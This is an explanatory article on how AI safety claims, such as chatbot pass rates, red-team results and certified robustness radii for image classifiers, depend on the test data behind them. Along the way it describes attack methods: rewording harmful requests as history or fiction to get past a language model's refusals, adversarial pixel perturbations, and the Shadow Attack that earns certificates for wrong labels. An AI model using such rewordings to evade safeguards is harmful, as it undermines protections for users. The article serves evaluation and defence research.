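# How Safety Claims About AI Depend on the Data They Were Checked Against

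## What does it mean for a safety claim to depend on its data?

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that the system does not fail in some harmful way, or does so only rarely. Developers publish such claims when they release a model, auditors put them in reports, and vendors repeat them to customers. Most are based on tests, and someone has to choose the test inputs, such as pictures for a classifier to label, requests for a chatbot to answer, or scenarios for a software agent to act in. A safety claim depends on its data if a different but equally honest choice of inputs would have produced a different result for the same system.

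The phrase "certified robust at radius 0.5" comes from research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "bus". An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A certificate is a proof, or a statistical bound of stated confidence, that no change smaller than a given size, called the certified radius, will alter the classifier's answer for one picture. At a radius of 0.5, the certificate covers changing a single pixel by up to about half of its full range, or ten pixels by up to about a sixth each.

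"99% safe responses" is a pass rate for a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Testers send the model a fixed set of requests, called a test suite, many of which ask for something harmful. A judge, which may be a person, a written rule or a second model, marks each reply as acceptable or not, and the pass rate is the share marked acceptable.

Anyone who describes an AI system as "red-teamed across all risk categories" is claiming that a red team tested it in every area of risk that matters, and usually implying that the team found nothing serious. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to make the system misbehave, as an attacker would.

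### The full form of a safety claim

A safety claim is short for a longer statement that a specific system showed a specific result when tested with a given procedure, judge, reference set, and summary rule. The reference set is the collection of inputs the testers used. The summary rule turns many separate outcomes into one figure, such as the share of successes or the worst case.

Two published results illustrate how much the short wording of a claim leaves out. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified an image classifier by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the most common answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a pass rate above 99% and the outcome of a cybersecurity red-team exercise by the testing company Gray Swan. Both documents give the conditions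 along with the numbers, so a reader can write out the claims in full.

| Part of the claim | Certificate | Pass rate | Red-team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Image classifier with added noise (level 0.25) | Claude Fable 5.1 with the instructions used on Anthropic's chat website, without further production safeguards | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Procedure | 100,000 noisy copies of each picture | One request, one reply | Automated attacker trained on many attack strategies |
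| Judge | The picture's correct label, and a bound with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong radius | Deliberately strict grading of whether the reply helped with the harm | Whether the attacker obtained useful information |
| Reference set | 500 pictures from the ImageNet test set | Requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | 100 harmful queries and 100 with both good and bad uses |
| Summary rule | Share of pictures correct and certified at 0.5 | Share of harmless replies | Count of successful queries |
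| Result | 49% | 99.53% | 2 of 200 |
| Source | Cohen and colleagues | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Changing any part of the sentence makes it a different claim. The 49% means that the guarantee held for about half of the test pictures. For the rest, the classifier gave a wrong answer or could not certify its answer out to 0.5. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier that is confidently wrong about a picture can hold a certificate for its wrong answer, which is why researchers count only the pictures that are both certified and correct. The 99.53% is the model's score with the website's instructions; without them, the same model scored 94.67% on the same evaluation. Gray Swan's result concerns cybersecurity, so a claim about all risk categories would need a comparable entry for each of the others.

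Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate, the probability of a harmful response, depends on the model, the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who attacks, and for what purpose) and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) reached the same view by experiment in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five public safety benchmarks, each with its own requests and scoring method, and paired each one's requests with every other one's scoring method. They concluded that the scores are not intrinsic properties of a model.

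### Samples, populations and deployment

People usually care about a reference set because of the wider collection it represents. Statisticians call the examined items the sample and the wider collection the population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an AI evaluation as a sample from a larger, unseen population.

The same percentage can describe either the sample or the population. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a somewhat different score. One model can therefore clearly outperform another on the fixed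 questions even when the evidence does not show which is better on the broader population.

Even that wider population consists of questions like those in the benchmark. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs the system receives in use. Kaur describes it as a mixture of ordinary traffic, requests that resemble misuse, and deliberate attacks, with variants in other languages, in code or as role-play. The proportions will differ between a school's homework helper and a public programming tool. Attackers also change the proportions by repeating whatever works.

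Applying results from the reference set to the deployment distribution requires a linking assumption, which is that the results carry over. Kaur argues that no test result can replace this assumption. Suppose a system always responds harmfully to a class of requests that makes up a tiny share of the test distribution but nearly all of the inputs in use. Testers will very probably see no harmful responses, while nearly every response in deployment does harm. If Q is the test distribution, P is the deployment distribution, and h equals 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, then a clean test limits the average of h under Q but, on its own, puts no limit on the average of h under P. The case is extreme, and real test suites are presumably not so unrepresentative, but ruling it out requires knowledge about the users, the attackers and how the suite was built, which the score doesn't contain.

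A certificate is a local guarantee that covers a single input and its near surroundings. Brau and colleagues define a classifier f as ε-robust at a point x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. A global property would hold for every input, or for the system as a whole, as in "this classifier is robust". Robust accuracy falls between the two. It is the probability that the classifier is both correct and ε-robust on an input drawn from some distribution. Researchers know that distribution only through a finite test set, so they estimate the probability by counting certified test pictures. The proof covers the neighbourhood of each certified picture, but extending the result to pictures outside the test set relies on ordinary sampling.

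### One model, two test suites

Suppose a language model gives a harmful reply to 0.5% of direct requests for harmful help, and to 20% of such requests when someone rewords them, say as a question about the past or as a scene in a story. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic applies to any suite that mixes easy and hard items.)

A mostly direct suite has 950 direct requests and 50 reworded ones, so 5% of it is reworded. On average the model fails on 4.75 of the direct requests and 10 of the reworded ones. That is 14.75 failures in 1,000, and a pass rate of 98.5%. An evenly split suite has 500 of each kind. Now the model fails on 2.5 direct requests and 100 reworded ones, and its pass rate is 89.75%. Nobody touched the model between the two tests. If w is the reworded share of a suite, then

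pass rate = 0.995 − 0.195 × w

and the author of the suite can obtain any value from 99.5% down to 80% by choosing w.

The model has no single real pass rate, because the rate depends on the mix of requests. Philosophers of probability call the general difficulty the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class we put it in. This model replies acceptably 98.5% of the time when one request in twenty is reworded, and 89.75% of the time when one in two is. The first figure might apply to an office assistant whose users seldom try to get round a refusal, and the second to a public chatbot that attracts people who do. If an attacker rewords every request, the pass rate is 80%, well below either suite's headline figure.

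A reader who has both failure rates can compute the pass rate for any mix of direct and reworded requests, but only with the linking assumption that those requests fail at the same rates as the tested ones. The 20% was measured on particular rewordings, and a kind of request that is in neither suite could have any failure rate.

### Silent and stated dependence

Every measurement depends on what the measurer looked at, so dependence on data is not a defect in itself. But some claims mention the data and others omit them. "98.5% of replies were acceptable on a suite with 5% reworded requests" includes the data, while "98.5% safe" leaves them out. The short form often does no harm among specialists, because a researcher who reads "49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet" can fill in most of the rest from habit. It misleads when someone repeats it to a reader without that habit, who will naturally take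 it as a description of the system.

Some safety claims state only part of the data they depend on. Kaur discusses an example from the model card (a technical summary for the public) of Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. The model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, a pass rate of 98.8%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card reports only how many prompts failed. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but readers can't calculate it from what Anthropic published.

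Silent dependence is different from fraud and error. If a developer deletes some of the failures before computing the rate, or a faulty script counts crashed runs as refusals, the figure is a false report of the test. Under silent dependence the figure is correct, and adding the missing words makes the claim accurate. The distinction is less clear when a developer runs both of the suites above and publishes only the 98.5%. That figure is still correct, but the developer knew about the other one, and I doubt many buyers would accept sound arithmetic as an excuse for leaving it out.

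### What the omission costs a decision maker

Readers need to know which benchmark produced a safety score, because safety benchmarks do not all measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight of them and found that they are not interchangeable measures of a single safety property. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) list release criteria, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy among the uses of benchmarks with fixed items, which they consider poorly suited to showing how systems behave in the real world. Keller, Steed and Bergman, who are NIST staff, write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, and that people apply some results beyond the test setting without justification.

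Suppose a developer's internal rule permits release at a pass rate of 95%. The model in the worked example meets that threshold on the mostly direct suite but not on the evenly split one, and it fails once reworded requests exceed about 23% of the suite. If a release committee sees only "98.5% safe", the suite's author has in effect made the release decision by choosing the mix of requests.

Suppose a rival model fails on 1.475% of requests, whether direct or reworded. On the mostly direct suite, the two models have the same score, so the buyer has no reason to prefer either. On the evenly split suite, the rival still scores 98.5%, but the original model drops to 89.75%. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) calls such pairs "benchmark twins": systems with identical benchmark evidence that call for different actions in deployment. Where twins are possible, a buyer can't decide what to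 do from the score alone. A buyer who knew that 95% of the suite was direct requests could at least ask about the rest.

Regulators have to compare figures from many developers. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that the classification brings heavier obligations. They argue that a score's validity as evidence depends on the claim drawn from it, and that a wider claim needs more support. A count of harmful replies to medical questions may be good evidence about replies to such questions but weak evidence that a system is ready for real-world use. Without the data behind the score, a regulator cannot tell how wide a claim the score supports. Khan and Hadfield-Menell add that a rule that requires an evaluation without specifying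 what counts as valid evidence lets the developer choose the requests, the scoring and the threshold. In the worked example, the choice of requests alone changes the result by almost nine percentage points.

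## What does a certified radius guarantee, and for which inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case, an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labels it a gibbon. To prove anything about slight changes, researchers need to measure them, usually with a norm, which turns a whole pattern of pixel changes into a single size. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of size 1.0 could take one value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 of their 255 brightness levels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 may alter every value by up to a tenth of the range.

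A certifier checks whether a classifier is locally robust at an input, meaning that no change to the input of size at most ε, in the chosen norm, alters the classifier's prediction. A certifier is sound if it approves only inputs at which the classifier is locally robust, and complete if it also approves all such inputs. Most practical certifiers are sound but incomplete, so when one rejects an input, an adversarial example may lie nearby, or the certifier may simply have been unable to prove that none exists. Soundness guarantees also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, and proposes a repair based on interval arithmetic.

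### From noisy votes to a radius

The method that Cohen and colleagues used is called randomized smoothing. It turns an existing "base" classifier into a "smoothed" one, whose answer is the winner of the vote among noisy copies. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), and its level is σ. Certifying one picture takes four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the picture and take the most common answer as the candidate.
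2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower bound on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate's label. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives these radii:

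| Lower bound p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 or less | zero or negative | none |

The formula works because the noisy copies of a picture overlap heavily with the noisy copies of a slightly altered picture, so the vote cannot change much between them. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base classifiers consistent with p, the one that loses the most votes when an attacker adds a change δ splits the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even with that classifier, the candidate keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.99, a change of size 1.0 leaves the candidate with at least 63% of the vote. At size 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and the guarantee ends. The guarantee holds however the base classifier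 works, and no one who knows only p can prove a larger radius.

Certifying a large radius requires many votes. If there were only 100 noisy copies and 99 agreed, the lower bound at the same confidence would be about 0.91 and the radius 0.67. Even 100,000 unanimous votes raise the lower bound only to about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 1.9 at this noise level.

A certified radius applies to one input. The same smoothed classifier can have a radius of 1.16 at one picture, 0.13 at the next and none at a third. The 0.5 in "49% at radius 0.5" is only a threshold for counting pictures. With the best noise level for each threshold, Cohen and colleagues' score fell to 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply if someone deploys the base classifier alone, perhaps because it is faster.

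### Bound propagation and Lipschitz methods

The two main alternatives to smoothing are bound propagation and complete methods. Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could take and computes, layer by layer, the range each part of the network could then produce. If the winning class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, no permitted change alters the answer. The computed ranges are usually wider than necessary, so some robust inputs fail the check. Complete methods avoid this imprecision, but no known algorithm solves the exact problem quickly in every case. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), hard instances often remain infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

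Lipschitz methods instead limit how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes. This limit is called the Lipschitz constant, L. The certified ℓ2 radius is the winning score's lead over the runner-up, divided by L√2. For example, a lead of 0.9 in a network with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.64. Computing the radius takes a single ordinary run of the network, but engineers must first design and train the network to keep L small and the leads large. Brau and colleagues add that standard attention layers, the central component of language models, have no finite L.

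### From single inputs to certified accuracy

A certificate for one photograph gives a developer no guarantee about the next one. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers want to know about all the "relevant" neighbourhoods, but this set has no formal characterization, so they often estimate it from the inputs in a test set. The usual estimate is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the classifier is both correct and certified at ε. Certified accuracy can also be defined for a whole distribution D, as the probability that an input drawn from D meets both conditions.

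Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that researchers often leave unsaid what this number implies about a model's wider behaviour, and prove a theorem that fills the gap. Let F be the classifier and F* the true labelling. An attacker sees each input x drawn from D and adds a change δ of size at most ε, chosen in any way at all. Call the distribution of altered inputs D′. Then

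certified accuracy of F on D ≤ ordinary accuracy of F on D′

for every such attacker. There are two assumptions. The separation assumption is that any two inputs that can occur under D and have different true labels lie at least 2ε apart. The stable-label assumption is that no change of size ε or less alters the true label of an input that can occur under D. The proof has five steps:

1. By definition, accuracy on D′ is the probability that F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ), with x drawn from D and δ chosen by the attacker.
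2. True labels are stable, so F*(x + δ) = F*(x). Accuracy on D′ is therefore the probability that F(x + δ) = F*(x).
3. Replace the attacker's δ with the worst permitted change for each x. The probability can only fall or stay the same.
4. Now count an input only if F is correct at x and certified there. For such an input, F(x + δ) = F(x) = F*(x) for every permitted δ, so it also counted at step 3. A sound but incomplete certifier may miss others that counted, so the probability can again only fall or stay the same.
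5. What remains is the certified accuracy of F on D.

These steps use only the stable-label assumption. That assumption can hold only if inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, because the point halfway between two closer inputs would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

A certificate gives a stronger guarantee than a test against known attacks. The share of inputs still classified correctly after a fixed set of attacks is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because it holds against every attack within ε, including those not yet invented.

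Because step 1 draws x from D, the theorem covers every bounded alteration of inputs from D, but no other inputs. If D describes tidy, centred photographs and users send blurred ones, the bound applies only to attacks on the tidy photographs. To use the bound in deployment, the developer needs the linking assumption that D matches the distribution of deployment inputs before any attacker alters them.

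The developer also can't observe certified accuracy on the distribution D directly. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Cohen and colleagues measured 49% certified accuracy on 500 pictures. If those pictures were independent draws from D, the inequality gives a lower limit of about 43.5% on the true figure, at 95% confidence. It can't correct for a sample drawn from the wrong distribution.

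### Testing the two assumptions

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured separation on four image datasets by finding, for every picture, the nearest training picture with a different label. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest such pair of training pictures was 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Experiments typically allow attacks of size 0.031, for which the theorem requires a separation of only 0.062. The other datasets also met the requirement, though two did so only after the researchers set aside a handful of noisy pictures and duplicates whose conflicting labels made the separation zero. These measurements cover only the datasets, and Yang and colleagues say they cannot determine the underlying distribution, which may contain closer pairs too rare to turn up.

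The theorem's bound can fail badly when ε is too large for the task. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ size of 0.4. They altered digits within that limit to make people read them as different digits. Where this worked, the classifier's certified predictions stayed the same and so were now wrong. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. Under the theorem's assumptions, no attacker limited to 0.4 could have pushed its accuracy below 87%. But changes of that size could change the true label, and the data were not quite separated enough either. Yang and colleagues found that the closest pair of MNIST training pictures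 with different labels was 0.737 apart, short of the required 0.8.

For photographs, the assumption that the true label stays the same within the radius looks much safer at the radii researchers can currently certify. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and the change had an ℓ2 size of 19, far above a radius of 0.5. A larger certified radius is not always better, because a classifier that keeps its answer after the true label has changed is making a mistake.

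### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

It would be convenient to drop the distribution and certify the classifier at every possible input. No classifier that gives at least two different answers can pass. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove it by taking one input with answer a and another with answer b, and moving in a straight line from one to the other. Somewhere on the way the answer changes. At that point both answers occur within any distance, however small, so the classifier is not locally robust there for any ε. (Digital pictures have finitely many brightness levels, but the same argument holds once ε is at least one step.)

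Their worked example is a classifier with a single numerical input. They trained it on five points, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1, and it learned to switch classes at about 0.6946. The nearest training point to the switch is 0.7, about 0.0054 away. A tester who checks only the training points will therefore find the classifier robust at all five for any ε below 0.0054, even though it isn't robust for any positive ε at 0.6946.

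Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile, and that competitions that sample test points and report networks as robust are necessarily in error. They are right about global claims, because no classifier worth using is robust at every input, whatever its results on a test set. But local guarantees still hold, including the certificate at 0.7. Certified accuracy is a count of the inputs that have such a certificate, and it does not imply that all inputs do.

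Letting the model abstain makes a global guarantee possible. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) calls a model ε-globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same answer or abstains on at least one. A developer can build such a model by releasing an answer only where a sound certifier confirms local robustness at ε/2. If two inputs within ε of each other received different answers, their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both, and the underlying classifier would have to give it both answers, which is impossible.

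This property is global, and its proof uses no dataset. But a model that always abstains has it too. A useful model must also answer often, and how often it answers depends on the inputs. In the one-number example, global robustness at ε = 0.1 requires abstaining between about 0.645 and 0.745, a range that contains the training point 0.7. The model would answer on the other four of its five training points, but it would rarely answer on inputs clustered around 0.7.

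### Certification at the moment of use

A developer can also certify each input as it arrives. The system runs the classifier and the certifier together, returns the answer if the certificate reaches ε, and otherwise abstains or passes the input to a person. Mangal and colleagues prove that if the attacker's changes never exceed ε, no input the system answers is an adversarial example. Suppose the system answers an input x that an attacker made from an original x″. Then x″ is within ε of x, so the certificate at x covers it, and the classifier gives both the same answer.

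This argument doesn't use a test set, so the guarantee for that input holds even if the picture is unlike the developer's test data or any earlier photograph. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains that the developer does have to certify in the right direction. For pixel changes, the direction makes no difference because the distance from x to x″ is the same as the distance from x″ to x. But if an attacker can insert words into a text, the certificate for the received text must cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original.

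A failed check provides no guarantee, since the cause may be an attack, an ordinary input near a class boundary, or a weak certifier. An attacker can also push inputs towards the boundary so that the system keeps abstaining, which does not change any answers but can make the service useless. Predicting how often the system will answer therefore still depends on test data.

Speed is the other obstacle. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, cut the computation needed for smoothing by nearly a factor of ten by replacing much of the sampling with direct calculation. Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz methods here because the developer can compute L once in advance. Those methods also avoid the small error rate of sampling. At a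 0.1% chance of error per certificate, a smoothed system that issues a million certificates could issue up to about 1,000 incorrect ones on average.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation, but its guarantee again depends on data. They replace the certifier with a faster substitute and tune it on a calibration set of unlabelled inputs. In their ImageNet test, at a radius of 0.14, the certification step took one run of the model instead of 1,950, and the substitute approved 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The guarantee is that, on average over future inputs, at most a chosen share (5% in this test) are both approved and successfully attacked. It does not apply to any particular input, class or group of users. Unlike the full certificate, it requires the calibration inputs to come from the same distribution as the unaltered inputs in deployment.

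### Certificates for wrong and altered inputs

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate provides less information about security than it seems to. The certified radius is a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often describe it, only if the classifier's current answer is correct and the input has not been altered. For example, a classifier could ignore its input and always assign the same class a probability of 0.75. With noise level 0.5, the smoothing formula would certify every picture at a radius of about 0.34, even though nearly every answer would be wrong.

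*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents the "Shadow Attack", which lets an attacker get a strong certificate for a wrong label. The attack makes large changes to a picture that people barely notice. The classifier mislabels the altered picture, and the certifier certifies that label.

This is consistent with the theorem about certification at the moment of use, because the attacker breaks the theorem's premise. Suppose a system accepts answers with a certified radius of at least 0.5. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier correctly labels "dog" and changes it by 3.0, moving it deep inside the region that the classifier labels "bus", where the certified radius is 1.16. The system accepts "bus". The certificate is true, since the classifier labels every picture within 1.16 of the altered one "bus", but the original photograph is 3.0 away.

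The position of Mangal and colleagues holds up only as a claim about how far an attacker must move an input. If the system returns an answer with certified radius R, then anyone who changed that answer by altering the input must have moved the input by more than R. Cullen and colleagues accept this, writing that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to keep within the certified bound. The part of their own argument that holds up is that a certificate is no evidence that an input is untouched or that its label is correct. "Not an adversarial example" has to mean that no alteration within ε changed the answer. If the classifier mistook the original image of a dog for a bus, it can still make that mistake with a valid certificate.

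The constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer, does badly on certified accuracy because that measure counts only correct answers. On 1,000 equally common classes, it would score 0.1%. Calculating certified accuracy requires labels, which a system in use doesn't have. A developer who certifies an answer at the moment of use doesn't need a test set to determine whether a bounded attack changed it. But to estimate how often certified answers are right, the developer still needs labelled test data and has to assume that deployment resembles those data.

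The two groups still disagree about whether real attackers keep to the bound. Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to small, norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement, and argue that nobody can define "looks the same" in general precisely enough to certify it. Cullen and colleagues reply that attackers need not use small changes, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to search, so developers should show certificates only to people they trust. The answer depends on the system. An attacker who can tamper only faintly with a signal may well stay within the bound, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign does not, because changing just 100 pixel values from black to white is a change of ℓ2 size 10.

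### Attacks measured in a different norm

An attacker can also make changes that are tiny by one measure and large by another. Cullen and colleagues work out how much of a certificate carries over from one measure to another. Changing each of a picture's d pixel values by t produces an ℓ2 change of t√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers all changes of up to r/√d per value, but only some larger ones.

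For photographs this is a severe reduction. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. With a certified radius of 0.5, every value can change by up to about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale, and the guarantee still holds. If an attacker shifts every value by one level, which no one would see, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, three times the certified radius. The classifier's prediction may stay the same after such a change, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

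A guarantee carries over better from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 than from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r covers every ℓ2 change of size up to r, because no single pixel value can change by more than the ℓ2 size of the whole change. An attacker allowed a larger ℓ2 change can exceed the certified radius by concentrating the change on a few pixels.

Some changes are hard to describe in either norm. Sliding a photograph one pixel to the left preserves its content but can greatly change the pixel values along every sharp edge, and Cullen and colleagues note that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover shifts and rotations. Researchers have built separate rotation certificates, which limit the angle rather than the change in pixel values.

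## How much does a certified score change when the test data change?

Suppose that, for a smoothed classifier with noise level 0.5, the correct label gets 99% of the noisy votes on every easy picture, and the classifier mislabels every hard one. The smoothing formula gives each easy picture a certified radius of 1.163, and each hard picture counts as zero. If 90% of the test pictures are easy, the average certified radius is 1.05. If only half are easy, the average drops to 0.58 and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 drops from 90% to 50%, even though the classifier and its certificates are the same.

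Like a pass rate, the average depends on the mix of inputs, and a published average on its own does not give that mix.

### What the average certified radius hides

Researchers in randomized smoothing often rank their methods by average certified radius, counting pictures the model mislabels as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customized a model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average alone and did not have higher certified accuracy at every radius.

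Their main theorem is that a useless classifier can have an average as large as anyone likes. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a task with K classes and a classifier that always names the most common class. It is right on at least 1/K of the test pictures.
2. Its noisy votes are always unanimous. With N unanimous votes and an allowed error of α, the lower bound on the winning probability is α^(1/N), so each correctly labelled picture has radius σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
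3. The average over the whole test set is therefore at least (σ/K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
4. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit, so some number of votes takes the average past any target.

The growth in step 4 is extremely slow. On ten equally common classes, with σ at 0.5 and the usual 100,000 votes, the constant classifier averages 0.19. A classifier trained in the simplest way, on pictures with added noise, averages 0.56 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. To beat that by adding votes alone, the constant classifier would need more than 10²⁹ votes per picture. It is much easier to increase its average by raising the noise level, since noise cannot hurt a classifier that ignores its input. With σ at 3, the constant classifier averages 1.14, higher than any CIFAR-10 average in the paper. Comparing methods only at equal noise levels removes this advantage, but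 readers could miss it when an average is quoted without its noise level.

The problem appears at realistic numbers of votes when there are two classes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gets 90% of the noisy votes right on every picture, using σ = 1 and equal numbers of pictures in each class. The last row applies the same formula to the usual 100,000 votes.

| Votes per picture | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90% classifier |
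|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The constant classifier has the higher average in three of the four rows, even though it mislabels half the pictures and the other classifier mislabels none.

This happens because the radius in the smoothing formula climbs steeply as the vote nears unanimity. With σ at 1 and 100,000 votes, raising a picture's share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising another picture's share from 0% to 76% adds about the same amount to the average radius. Raising a hard picture's share from 10% to 45% adds nothing, because the classifier still gets it wrong.

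A developer who wants a higher average therefore has a reason to neglect hard pictures. To test how far neglect alone could go, Sun and colleagues trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures for 60 or 70 of its 150 passes through the data. They then discarded every training picture on which the network labelled fewer than 40% or 50% of the noisy copies correctly. That left 91% of the training set at noise level 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.0. For the rest of the training they showed the network its easiest pictures more often, and searched for noise patterns that could still fool it. They compared the result with simple noise training and with CAT-RS, the method that previously had the highest average. These are the scores on the test set at noise level 0.5:

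| Training method | Average radius | Correct (radius 0) | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 27.1% |
| Training on easy pictures | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 29.0% |

The method with the highest average gets the fewest pictures right. Its lead over CAT-RS is small here and disappears at noise level 0.25, where its mean over three repeat runs was 0.561, against 0.562 for CAT-RS. At noise level 1.0 it leads clearly, by 0.844 to 0.815. Discarding pictures, when used on its own, did little harm at noise level 0.25, where it raised the average from 0.486 to 0.515 and left accuracy almost unchanged. At 1.0 it raised the average from 0.534 to 0.665 but cut accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

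The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but they object to summarizing it in one average. They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each, when everyone uses the same number of votes and the same confidence level.

When those settings vary, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of p, the share of noisy votes that the correct class receives on each picture. A user can work out certified accuracy for other settings from this distribution without running the model again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ at 1.0, 100 votes and 99% confidence requires p of at least 0.81. Their own model reached that on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy under those settings. One model counts as better than another only if, for every threshold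 from 0.5 to 1, it has more pictures with p above that threshold. In many pairs, neither model meets this condition.

The distribution would show the difference between the two test sets in the opening example, because 90% of pictures would reach p = 0.99 in one set and 50% would in the other. Applying the distribution to other pictures still requires the linking assumption.

### Random seeds and small test sets

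Chance in training can change a certified score more than a change of method does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network to recognize MNIST handwritten digits, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. All ten were about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran a leading verification program on the first 100 test digits, with a five-minute limit for each. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.007, the program certified an average of 54.3 digits per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

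The choice of radius probably explains part of the spread. The average score was 81.6 at a radius of 0.006 and 22.3 at 0.008, so a network with slightly larger certified radii than similar networks can score far higher at 0.007. Sampling error explains little of the spread, because the standard error on 100 digits is only about five points for a network that certifies about half of all digits.

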